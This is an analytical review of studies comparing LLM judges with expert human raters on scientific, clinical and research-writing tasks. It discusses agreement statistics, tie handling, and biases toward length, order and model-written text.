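Hwang and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure agreement on single pairs of answers (instance level) and on the final ranking of the systems (system level). The system-level correlation was 0.40 overall and 0.60 on the pairs where the experts agreed. The corresponding instance-level correlations were 0.25 and 0.36.

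Suppose systems X and Y answer the same 100 questions, and both the experts and the judge prefer X's answer on 60 of them.

| | Judge prefers X | Judge prefers Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer X | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Experts prefer Y | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge and the experts both prefer X by 60 to 40, so they rank the two systems the same way. But they agree on only 52 questions, exactly the number expected by chance with these totals, so Cohen's kappa is zero. This judge would be useful for deciding which system to buy, but not for deciding which of X's answers to distrust, because its verdicts don't show where X did badly.

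High agreement with experts on individual pairs doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. If the experts prefer system X to system Y on 52 of 100 questions and the judge agrees with them on 90, but all ten of its errors favour Y, then X wins only 42 and drops to second place. Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but errors that always favour the same system do not.

Similarly, the judge ranked a research assistant called Elicit second of the six systems, while the experts ranked it fifth. Without Elicit, the system-level correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. Hwang and colleagues suggest that converting every report to one format may have made Elicit's reports less readable. The perfect correlation is weak evidence for the judge, since it covers only five systems and the researchers removed the worst mismatch after seeing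 the results.

Other studies show that averaging doesn't always bring a judge's ranking into line with the experts'. When Zhong and colleagues compared a judge's ranking of 16 models with one from expert votes, the correlation was 0.97 in finance but only 0.53 in biomedicine. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while the judge put them near the bottom.

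Treating small gaps in a judge's scores as ties can improve its agreement with people on single pairs. In the 112 blinded votes collected for *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, the study of scientific question answering, people called a tie 51 times. The judge's picks matched the human verdicts, ties included, 63% of the time. Counting any gap of up to one point as a tie raised agreement to 77%.

This judge had an easier task than the SciArena judges because it scored each answer against a reference answer and a checked rubric. The study calls its voters "human assessors" and doesn't describe their training, so it is weaker evidence about agreement with experts.

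### Does deeper expertise change the result?

Hwang and colleagues then varied how well the experts knew the subject of each question. In the "near-expert" test, the four computer scientists judged answers to questions they had marked as within or near their own field. In the "deep-expert" test, all five experts wrote questions about topics they knew intimately and judged the answers.

| | Random questions | Near their field | Their own questions |
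|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 600 | 60 | 75 |
| Judge agrees with expert | 51.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Instance-level correlation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a researcher with general knowledge of the area more than a specialist in the exact topic. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With so few pairs, a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance. The two tests also used different questions, and the mathematician took part only in the second. Another system, Falcon, replaced Elicit in the deep-expert test, which should have helped the judge if anything, since Elicit had caused much of the earlier disagreement.

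The judge's agreement with experts' own relevance ratings rose from 43.3% of pairs in the near-expert test to 54.7% in the deep-expert test. For citation recall, agreement fell from 63.3% to 53.3%, perhaps because specialists expect more support for a claim.

In a follow-up study, the experts looked again at 151 passages where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, and saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. They firmly kept their own verdict in about 15% to 17% of cases in both tests. In the rest, near-experts more often switched to the judge's verdict, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion.

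The passages came from 20 reports chosen for their high disagreement, so the percentages don't apply to reports in general. They do suggest that people with less specific knowledge are easier for a judge to persuade. Experts should therefore vote before they see a judge's explanation, or some of their agreement with the judge may come from the explanation.

Agreement also depends on what the experts are asked. In the near-expert test, the judge's score for answer recall matched the experts' overall preference on only 25.0% of pairs, but it matched their ratings of coverage on 58.3%. The comparison with overall preference made the judge's measure of coverage look much worse than it was, because the experts also weighed other things, and to differing degrees.

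### Clinical answers

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 requests in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the experts' overall preference 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health. The experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time, respectively.

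Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by four points, or one question out of 25, in each field. The same instruction cut agreement on which mental-health answer was clearer from 70% to 40%, but those percentages come from only about ten questions. Because the models are now old and the samples were small, the study is more useful today for the reasons the experts and the judge gave than for its agreement rates.

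A much larger test followed in June 2026. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool, and lightly reworded them. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 practising US physicians judged answers to questions from their own specialty without knowing which system had written each answer.

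The physicians compared the answers in each pair on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Each criterion had its own five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about equal" to "B much better". The three general models then judged the same pairs on the same scales, also with names hidden, and did little reasoning before each verdict.

Physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five measures and GPT-5.5 last. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 25 percentage points higher than its share of losses, while GPT-5.5's was 21 points lower. Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but differed on the others. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with the physicians, averaged over the five measures. Four systems form six pairs on each measure, or 30 in total, so if no ranks are tied,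 the correlation can be converted into the number of pairs that the judge and the physicians put in the same order.

| Judge | Average Kendall's τ | Pairs of systems in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Panel of all three models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

A random ranking would order 15 pairs correctly on average. A judge that put OpenEvidence first on every measure and got every other pair wrong would also score 15. GPT-5.5 and the panel each ordered fewer than 15 pairs correctly, so each must have put another system first on at least one measure. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility.

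The physicians' ranking of the middle models was uncertain, so a mismatch there is not necessarily the judge's error. On accuracy, the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equal, with win margins of −1.5 and −2.1 points.

The panel did worse than two of its three members. The published correlations don't show whether this was due to GPT-5.5's bias or to mistakes the judges shared. All three judges had also written some of the answers, so a panel of models that had written none would be a fairer test.

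Feng and colleagues call the judges overconfident because the judges' win margins were more extreme than the physicians'. Some of this difference could come from the study's design, since the judges were prompted to declare a tie only when they truly could not tell the answers apart. Physicians called about 45% of the accuracy comparisons between Claude and Gemini equal, which pulls their margin towards zero.

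Averaging over people also shrinks margins. If 60% of physicians prefer X's answer on each question, X leads by 20 points, but a judge that always sides with the majority gives X a lead of 100 points. A judge can therefore give good verdicts and still produce extreme margins, which mislead anyone who reads them as the size of the difference that physicians would notice.

Individual votes in this study were noisy. Two physicians judging the same pair gave ratings within one step of each other 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 52% expected if ratings were spread evenly at random over the five steps. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four measures and only 0.09 on verifiability. The median comparison took about two minutes, which left little time to check sources. The rankings are more reliable than individual votes because they average hundreds of votes.

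OpenEvidence also supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers, who have no affiliation with the company, planned the analysis in advance and did it without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians who received the survey completed it. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also ranked its answers first. So did the full group on a separate set of 187 questions, though with a smaller lead on accuracy. These checks make it less likely that familiarity with the product explains the whole result. The checks matter less for the comparison between judges and physicians, since both saw the same answers.

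### Citations that support the claim

In the 985 written comments that SciArena users left with their votes, the quality of citations was the most common reason for a preference, at 23.4%. Completeness and depth came next at 19.1%, followed by directly answering the question at 16.3%. Factual accuracy came up in only 5.0%, which may understate how much researchers care about it, because the citation category already includes whether the cited papers exist, and voters can't mention an error they haven't noticed.

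Zhao and colleagues had o4-mini label each citation by whether it supported the answer, then added these labels to the Bradley–Terry model of the votes. Supporting citations made an answer more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones made it less likely to win by about the same amount (−0.154). The number of citations had little effect (0.039). On Search Arena, a similar site for general questions, visitors favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones.

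Judges often can't make this distinction because they receive only the text of the answer, while the experts could open the sources. Hou and colleagues found that all four of their judges preferred answers that drew on a wider spread of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in that spread raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 percentage points with the judges and by about 2 points with SciArena's experts.

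Hou and colleagues also studied 169 pairs from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions. Its expert raters were less likely to choose an answer if its in-text citations did not match its reference list, but the judges were not. The researchers then corrupted one answer's reference list in each pair. Scrambling the words in the titles or giving wrong years made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the links between references, so that each pointed to the wrong paper, reduced their preference by only 2 to 4 points. Random wrong years in the past also reduced it more than impossible years in the future. The judges were clearly sensitive to changes in the references, but one would not expect this pattern from a judge that was checking whether they were valid.

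Giving the judge the evidence helps but doesn't remove the problem. In another part of the study by Hwang and colleagues, 15 researchers checked 80 claims against excerpts from the cited sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not.

Experts may also respond to how citations look. Feng and colleagues randomly assigned a third of their physicians to see each answer's citations as well as its text. OpenEvidence's margin on verifiability was 60 points in this group, compared with 26 among physicians who saw only the text. Its margin on accuracy was also larger, at 36 points compared with 25, although the statements in the answers were the same. The experiment can't show whether the physicians used the citations to check the answers or whether the citations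 made the answers look more credible.

### Length and completeness

The evidence on whether experts prefer longer answers is mixed. Longer answers won more often on SciArena, but the effect was little more than half as large as on Chatbot Arena. Hou and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of unique content, meaning content that only one of the two answers contained. SciArena's experts then showed no reliable preference for length itself, but they modestly preferred answers with more unique content. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-30B still strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one of the four models trained specifically as a judge, did not.

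On ResearchQA, the experts favoured longer answers more than the judges did. An extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21 points with the experts and at most 11 with the judges. A correction for length that improves agreement on one set of questions could therefore reduce it on another.

Physicians' ratings also varied with answer length. GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer. Its margin on completeness was −41 points when its answer was shorter and +29 when it was longer. On accuracy, the corresponding margins were −23 and +2. The difference in accuracy ratings may reflect a bias toward longer answers, since an extra paragraph doesn't make the other statements more accurate, but GPT-5.5 may also do better on the questions it answers at greater length. Judges and physicians agreed most closely on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer.

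The dietitians and psychologists in the 2024 study, who were judging advice for clients, often preferred short answers in simple language that would not overwhelm the reader. GPT-4 tended to judge more detailed answers as clearer. Stating in the prompt who will read the answer might reduce this kind of disagreement. Feng and colleagues told their judges that the reader was a physician, but they didn't test what difference this made.

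### Safety

Szymanski and colleagues found that experts and the judge, GPT-4, differed most seriously over harmful advice. One dietitian objected that an answer did not convey the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems. In its explanations, it tended to repeat details from the answers and credit the answers for following the instructions.

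Newer judges may be better at this, but the 2026 clinical study did not measure it directly. None of its five scales was about safety, so a physician who spotted a dangerous recommendation had to record it under accuracy or clinical utility. A vote on either scale counts the same whether the losing answer had the wrong dose or was merely less useful. Measuring a judge only by its agreement with overall votes has the same problem. A judge could match physicians on 90% of pairs and still miss every dangerous answer, if those answers were all in the other 10%.

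## Expert votes on research ideas, reports and peer reviews

A vote on a research proposal is partly a forecast, since the expert has to guess which idea would be worth months of work. For overall quality, *Ideation Arena* asks for this forecast directly, by having experts choose which of two ideas they would rather put time and resources into.

### How computer scientists compared proposals

The proposals came from 24 systems: 14 language models, and five research agents that each ran on two different models. For every task, the researchers took a recent methods paper in computer science and gave the systems the titles and abstracts of the works it cites, but not the paper itself. Each system had to find a gap in that literature and propose a new method, without searching the internet.

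The voters were 105 active researchers, from doctoral students to faculty members. They cast over 6,000 votes on pairs of proposals about topics they had said they knew. They did not see which systems had written the proposals. They compared each pair on five criteria (overall quality, novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity) and could choose A, B, a tie or "both bad". They were not allowed to look anything up, so their votes on novelty rest on the supplied abstracts and their own memory.

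Fourteen language models then judged the same pairs. The table gives the scores of seven.

| Judge | Overall quality | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4 | 65.8% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.6% | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.3% | 61.8% | 57.7% |
| o3 | 62.7% | 61.7% | 54.9% |
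| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Random guessing | 50.6% | 51.3% | 51.7% |

The paper concludes that current judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences. Every judge in the table has a higher agreement rate with experts than the 56.8% between two experts on overall quality, but comparing these figures is also misleading because they seem to treat ties differently.

### Why the two agreement rates don't match up

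The judges' scores include half credit for ties. The published score for random guessing fits the rule in the last column below.

| Two verdicts on a pair | Plain agreement | Judges' scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Both the same, including two ties | 1 | 1 |
| One tie and one winner | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposite winners | 0 | 0 |

A guesser who used each verdict as often as the experts did would score 51% under the judges' scoring but 41% under plain agreement.

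Experts called a tie in 10.6% of their votes on overall quality, counting "both bad" as a tie. If two experts' ties were independent, one would call a tie while the other picked a winner on about 19% of pairs. Giving half credit for those pairs would raise the experts' agreement from 56.8% to about 66%. Two judges scored higher than that, eleven were within four points of it, and GPT-4o was about seven points below it.

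The paper's wording could also mean that the 56.8% already includes half credit for ties. In that case, experts agreed only slightly more often than chance, and by the usual formula for the expert ceiling, no judge could score above about 68%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.6%, so this reading is unlikely. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's α, a chance-corrected measure related to Cohen's kappa, of 0.61. This value doesn't help decide between the readings, because with ties this common, neither can produce an α much above 0.4.

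On the more likely reading, the ceiling is about 78%, and the best judge scores five or six points below it. The paper's conclusion is right in that a judge gets many individual votes wrong, but another computer scientist would also get many wrong when voting on overall quality.

The conclusion is better supported for feasibility. Experts agreed on 53.8% of pairs and called ties more often, in 18.3% of votes. The same adjustment raises their agreement to about 69%, compared with 64.6% for the best judge and 55% to 60% for the other thirteen. The estimate depends heavily on how the ties were distributed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Feasibility is plausibly hard for a judge because a proposal can read well even if it assumes data sets that don't exist or more computing power than anyone has. The experts had instructions to watch for such assumptions.

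### Order, length and what wins votes

The researchers ran 500 comparisons in both orders with 11 of the judges. Ten of them gave the same overall verdict in both orders on 70.6% (Mistral Large) to 92.5% (Qwen3-Max) of pairs, while GPT-4o did so on only 45.0%. The researchers left out Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, because its original interface was no longer available, so its order sensitivity is unknown. The paper reports no repeated calls in the same order, so chance may explain some of the reversals.

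GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.6% with the answers in one order and 60.9% in the other. Swapping them changed which pairs it got wrong much more than how many. Qwen3-Max, the most consistent judge, averaged 67.1% accuracy over the two orders, less than the 70.3% of Kimi K2, whose consistency was 83.8%. With 500 pairs, these accuracy figures have a margin of error of about four points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked second on the full set but seventh of 11 on this sample.

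Length had a modest effect on both the experts and the judges. When two systems had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal in 55.8% of comparisons on overall quality, and the judges did so in 58.9%. The judges chose the longer proposal more often than the experts on novelty (58.8% against 52.8%) and significance (62.0% against 55.6%), but less often on feasibility (50.9% against 56.5%). The judges' figures leave out ties, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that a bias towards length explains most of the judges' errors.

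The proposals with the highest win rates contained formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans, while those with the lowest tended to read like abstracts. Across the 24 systems, overall quality ratings correlated especially strongly with specificity ratings. A concrete plan is easier to carry out, but nobody carried these out, so the votes show only which proposals were more convincing on paper. A convincing idea can still fail, as did the mathematically complex one that the specialists shared a preference for in Wen and Si's study of AI research ideas.

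Writing good proposals and judging them were different skills. Experts ranked GPT-5.1 first as a writer, but it was ninth as a judge. Gemini 3 Pro was tenth as a writer and first as a judge, so its judging score can't have come from favouring its own proposals.

The experts' ranking of the systems was much steadier than their individual votes. Rankings recalculated from 200 random halves of the voters had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. Averaged over the five criteria, pairs of specialists agreed on 54% of comparisons in the biology pilot and 56% in the physics pilot, and both fields put the four systems tested in the same order. The paper reports no scores for model judges in these two fields, so its results on judges apply only to computer science.

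### Literature reviews by people and by models

Models wrote all the proposals in that study. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao and colleagues) also included drafts by human authors, so it can show how a judge treats them. The study took topics from well-cited surveys in artificial intelligence, collected drafts from nine AI systems, and had 105 people with experience of writing AI papers compare drafts in areas they knew. These voters could look up citations and search for papers. Experts picked a winner in 904 comparisons between a human draft and an AI draft, and they chose the AI draft in 208 of them (23%).

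Qwen3-235B, an open model, judged 500 of the pairs once each. Experts had ranked the human drafts first of the ten competitors for overall usefulness, but the model ranked them eighth, with a rating of 310 compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2. It agreed with the experts on 60.6% of individual pairs, counting each tie called by an expert as half an agreement.

Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 between the judge's ranking and the experts'. The ratings printed in the paper give a higher figure, about 0.64, perhaps because the published correlation uses a different set of votes. Without the human drafts, the same ratings give 0.97. The judge ordered the nine AI systems as the experts did, except that it swapped two neighbouring pairs. Both swaps moved a Qwen system up one place. This is consistent with the judge slightly favouring its own model family, but two swaps are very weak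 evidence.

So nearly all of the disagreement over the ranking concerned the human drafts. The paper's explanation is instead that the judge can assess coverage of the literature but not structure or research suggestions. The ranking correlations partly support this, but agreement on single pairs doesn't, since it was lowest for coverage, at 58.6%, compared with 59.8% for structure and 62.0% for research suggestions.

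Two experts agreed on overall usefulness 86.1% of the time, far more often than in *Ideation Arena*. However, all five published expert agreement rates match whole numbers out of 36, so they may come from only 36 comparisons. If so, 86.1% is 31 out of 36, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 94%. Even the low end is well above the judge's 60.6%. On two other criteria, claim support and research suggestions, experts agreed only 55.6% of the time, and the judge was about as good as a second expert.

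### Do judges favour model-written text?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low ranking of human drafts to AI judges' bias towards AI writing. They add that a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with Qwen3-235B on 74.7% of verdicts about overall usefulness, which suggests the two models share some preferences that experts don't.

Other explanations are possible. The judge had only the two drafts, so it may have missed strengths in the human citations. The human drafts may also have differed in length or layout. The voters may even have been biased against model-written drafts. They saw no names, but people who use language models every day may recognise the style and mark it down. A cleaner test would have a model reword the human drafts without changing their content, then check whether the judge ranked the reworded versions higher.

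The problem also seems to be smaller with newer judges. With the same plain prompt, the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge that ranks the experts' top competitor eighth out of ten can't have a correlation above 0.66. If the comparison covered the same ten competitors, both judges must have placed the human drafts sixth or higher.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the judge by adding examples to its prompt. For each new pair, they included up to six earlier comparisons with similar structure or topic, the experts' verdicts on them, and three examples of research gaps. Qwen3-235B's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and GPT-5.4's from 0.77 to 0.95. With randomly chosen examples, Qwen3-235B reached 0.63, so choosing similar comparisons accounts for only part of the gain. In a small biology test, the full method raised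 the correlation from 0.59 to 0.88.

The example gaps all came from human-written drafts, so they may have taught the judge what a good research suggestion looks like, or only what a human draft looks like. Either would move the human drafts up the ranking, but only the first would help the judge choose between two AI drafts.

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* points to a related preference that doesn't depend on human authorship, because a model wrote both of the texts being compared. One was an ordinary analysis of a collection of documents, written in a single step. For the other, a series of prompts told the model to look for hidden assumptions, gaps and patterns, and to argue against its own conclusions. The 758 documents covered machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

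Judges from three model families all scored the structured analyses higher, by 8% to 32% depending on the judge and the field. Of four experts who didn't know which analysis was which, two preferred the ordinary version because it was more concrete and more careful about facts, one preferred the structured version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no real difference. The judges gave the structured analyses the most credit for identifying assumptions, but the two experts who preferred the ordinary version thought everyone in the field already knew these assumptions.

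Four people are too few to show how experts in general would divide, but they are enough to show that experts don't share the judges' preference. When judges from two model families compared the analyses without a rubric, they chose the structured one 96.2% of the time. If each expert were equally likely to prefer it, the chance that at most one of the four would do so is about 1 in 5,000.

The result without a rubric also rules out the scoring criteria as the only cause. The study's explanation is that what specialists leave unstated is mostly what they take for granted, so a model that spells it out tells them nothing new. A judge that isn't assessing the text for a particular reader can easily score such additions as insight. Describing what the reader already knows in the prompt might help, but the study's abstract reports no such test.

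Using another company's model as the judge wouldn't have solved the problem here, since Claude, GPT and GLM models all had the same preference. Researchers can avoid the question of authorship by comparing only model-written texts, as *Ideation Arena* did. They would still need expert votes to tell whether the judge rewards a writing style that models produce more readily than people do.

### Scientists rating hypotheses drawn from their own papers

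Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, extracted the research question from each of a set of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, removed the original hypotheses, and had 26 models propose their own. They sent each preprint author five of the models' hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

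Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini with literature search rated the hypotheses using the same rubric. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, and encouraging the models to use extreme scores spread the ratings out only slightly.

Bao and colleagues then turned the ratings into 5,000 pairs in which one scientist had rated one hypothesis above another. The version of o4-mini with search picked the scientist's choice in 43% of pairs on novelty, 41% on feasibility and 55% on probability. The results below 50% probably arose because the model had scored each hypothesis separately and often left the two tied or nearly tied, as GPT-5 did with chat answers in the best-of-N study, rather than because it preferred the lower-rated hypothesis. Because the model never compared two hypotheses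 directly, the survey is weak evidence about pairwise judges.

Ties don't explain all of the disagreement, however. Bao and colleagues also tested three reward models, which are trained on human preferences to give each answer a numerical score and rarely produce exact ties. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2, picked the scientist's choice 49% to 55% of the time.

The judges failed to predict some preferences that were personal to each scientist. Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. A judge can't identify these hypotheses without seeing the scientist's own. Giving the judges the scientist's ideas improved agreement slightly in most settings. Highly cited scientists were also less willing to adopt the AI hypotheses, even though they didn't rate the quality of those hypotheses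 any lower. Votes on which idea a scientist would pursue therefore don't measure only which idea is better.

Training on the scientists' ratings helped considerably more than prompting. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. The biology version was right on 69% of new pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social science version was right on 64%, 62% and 67%. Both versions learned from scientists who had agreed to rate AI-generated hypotheses about their own work, so they may predict other people's preferences less accurately.

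### How often peer reviewers agree

For comparison, Bao and colleagues measured how consistent human peer reviewers are. They collected 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences held between 2017 and 2025 and paired those submitted to the same conference. When one set of reviewers scored one paper in a pair higher, different reviewers of the same two papers agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper concludes that the trained models exceed this human standard.

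The comparison is unfair because conference reviewers usually score different papers. If a strict reviewer scores the first paper and a lenient one scores the second, the second can come out ahead even if both reviewers would have preferred the first. In the survey, the same scientist rated both hypotheses in each pair, so differences in strictness cancelled out. Reviewers who each read both papers would probably agree more than 61% of the time, and a pairwise judge ought to match that higher rate.

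The 61% is still useful for testing a judge against existing peer reviews. By the simple formula for the expert ceiling, even a perfect judge would match only about 73% of comparisons made from peer-review scores. A judge that matched 65% would therefore be about 8 points below the highest achievable agreement, rather than 35.

### Small checks in projects that rely on a judge

Many projects use a judge to measure their own system and then check the judge against a few people. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that looks for research directions that make sense but researchers are unlikely to think of. The system chooses unusual combinations of ideas from published papers on language models. An automated pipeline ran small experiments on 40 research ideas, ten from this system and ten each from Claude, Gemini and random selection, and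 wrote up 38 of them as reports. GPT-5.5 then compared pairs of reports in both orders.

The same Claude-based pipeline wrote every report, whichever system supplied the idea, so a general preference for model-written text couldn't favour one side. The judge also came from a different company than the writer. This design is sensible, but the judge could still have preferred certain topics or kinds of experiment.

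To check GPT-5.5 as a judge, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people judging each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the individual verdicts and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-5.5 follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

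Ten pairs are too few to support that conclusion firmly. In about one attempt in eleven, five people flipping coins on ten pairs would agree with one another at least 58% of the time, so the check doesn't clearly show a consensus to follow. If the 58% is right, each person picked the better report 70% of the time and the judge picked it 95% of the time. But the confidence interval for the judge's 68% goes down to 54%, and at 54% the judge would have picked the better report 60% of the time.

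The check also covers only part of the evidence. In a separate contest between the ideas themselves, Artiles and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to choose the idea that was plausible but less likely to occur to researchers, which is the kind of idea their system is built to produce. Their system won 55.6% of its matches, compared with 48.9% for Claude, and the gap widened to 72.2% against 27.8% when only the better half of each system's ideas took part. Yet ten human raters who scored ideas for coherence, feasibility, novelty and promise gave the two systems the same average, 4.03 out of 5. The two results don't contradict each other, because the raters and the judge were answering different questions, but no human verdicts support the larger lead. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work, which develops research tools commercially.

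*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* has a similar check. The project trained a model to write research proposals and used judges to compare them with reference proposals on the same topics. A judge trained on citations predicted impact, and GPT-5.1 assessed originality. Two annotators with at least five years' research experience then compared a sample of the pairs.

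The agreement rate for impact matches the paper's count of 46 out of 60. For originality, the paper reports 72.4% and a count of 43 out of 60, which is 71.7%. One of the two figures is probably an error, since 72.4% would fit 42 out of 58. The discrepancy makes no practical difference because sampling error is far larger.

| Check | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Artiles and colleagues, judge and one person | 34 of 50 (68%) | 54% to 80% |
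| Artiles and colleagues, judge and majority of five | 8 of 10 (80%) | 49% to 94% |
| Night Science, judge and annotator on impact | 46 of 60 (77%) | 65% to 86% |
| Night Science, judge and annotator on originality | 43 of 60 (72%) | 59% to 81% |
| Night Science, two annotators on impact | 12 of 15 (80%) | 55% to 93% |
| Night Science, two annotators on originality | 13 of 15 (87%) | 62% to 96% |

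The intervals for the Night Science judges should be somewhat wider than the table shows, because the two annotators judged 15 of the same pairs and those verdicts aren't independent. The intervals for judges and for people overlap in both projects, so we can't tell from either project whether its judge is better or worse than another person. A study would need about 360 independent judgments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of ten points, such as 68% versus 58%.

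The Night Science sample also probably contained some easy pairs, because it included proposals by an untrained 8-billion-parameter model. In the full experiment, the judges preferred the reference to this model's proposal on at least 97% of topics. Agreement on such pairs is weak evidence of agreement on close ones. Without a breakdown by system, readers can't tell how often the annotators agreed with the judges about the trained model's proposals, on which the paper's claims depend.

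The references were GPT-5.1's reconstructions of grant applications, based on award abstracts, project reports and later papers. The same model then judged their originality against the new proposals. If GPT-5.1 is biased toward its own writing, this would have made the trained system look worse than it was. The system still won 56% to 69% of these comparisons, depending on its size, so this bias can't explain its success, though it could have distorted the margin.

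Self-preference could affect the comparison in the other direction in *Matter to Mechanism* (Sourav, He and colleagues, 2026). In this benchmark, AI systems read a problem in materials science, such as a battery electrode that loses capacity, and propose a remedy with a physical mechanism behind it. Two experts reviewed the benchmark's structure and definitions. To check its automatic scores, the researchers used Gemini models as pairwise judges and showed them the answers in both orders. Three of the six systems they evaluated were also versions of Gemini, with different prompts or added retrieval.

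However, a judge that favours Gemini's way of writing would do so in both orders. This bias is less of a concern when comparing two Gemini systems than when comparing a Gemini system with a rival such as ChemDFM, a small chemistry model. For comparisons with rivals, Sourav and colleagues would need a judge from another company, and preferably verdicts from battery researchers on the same pairs.
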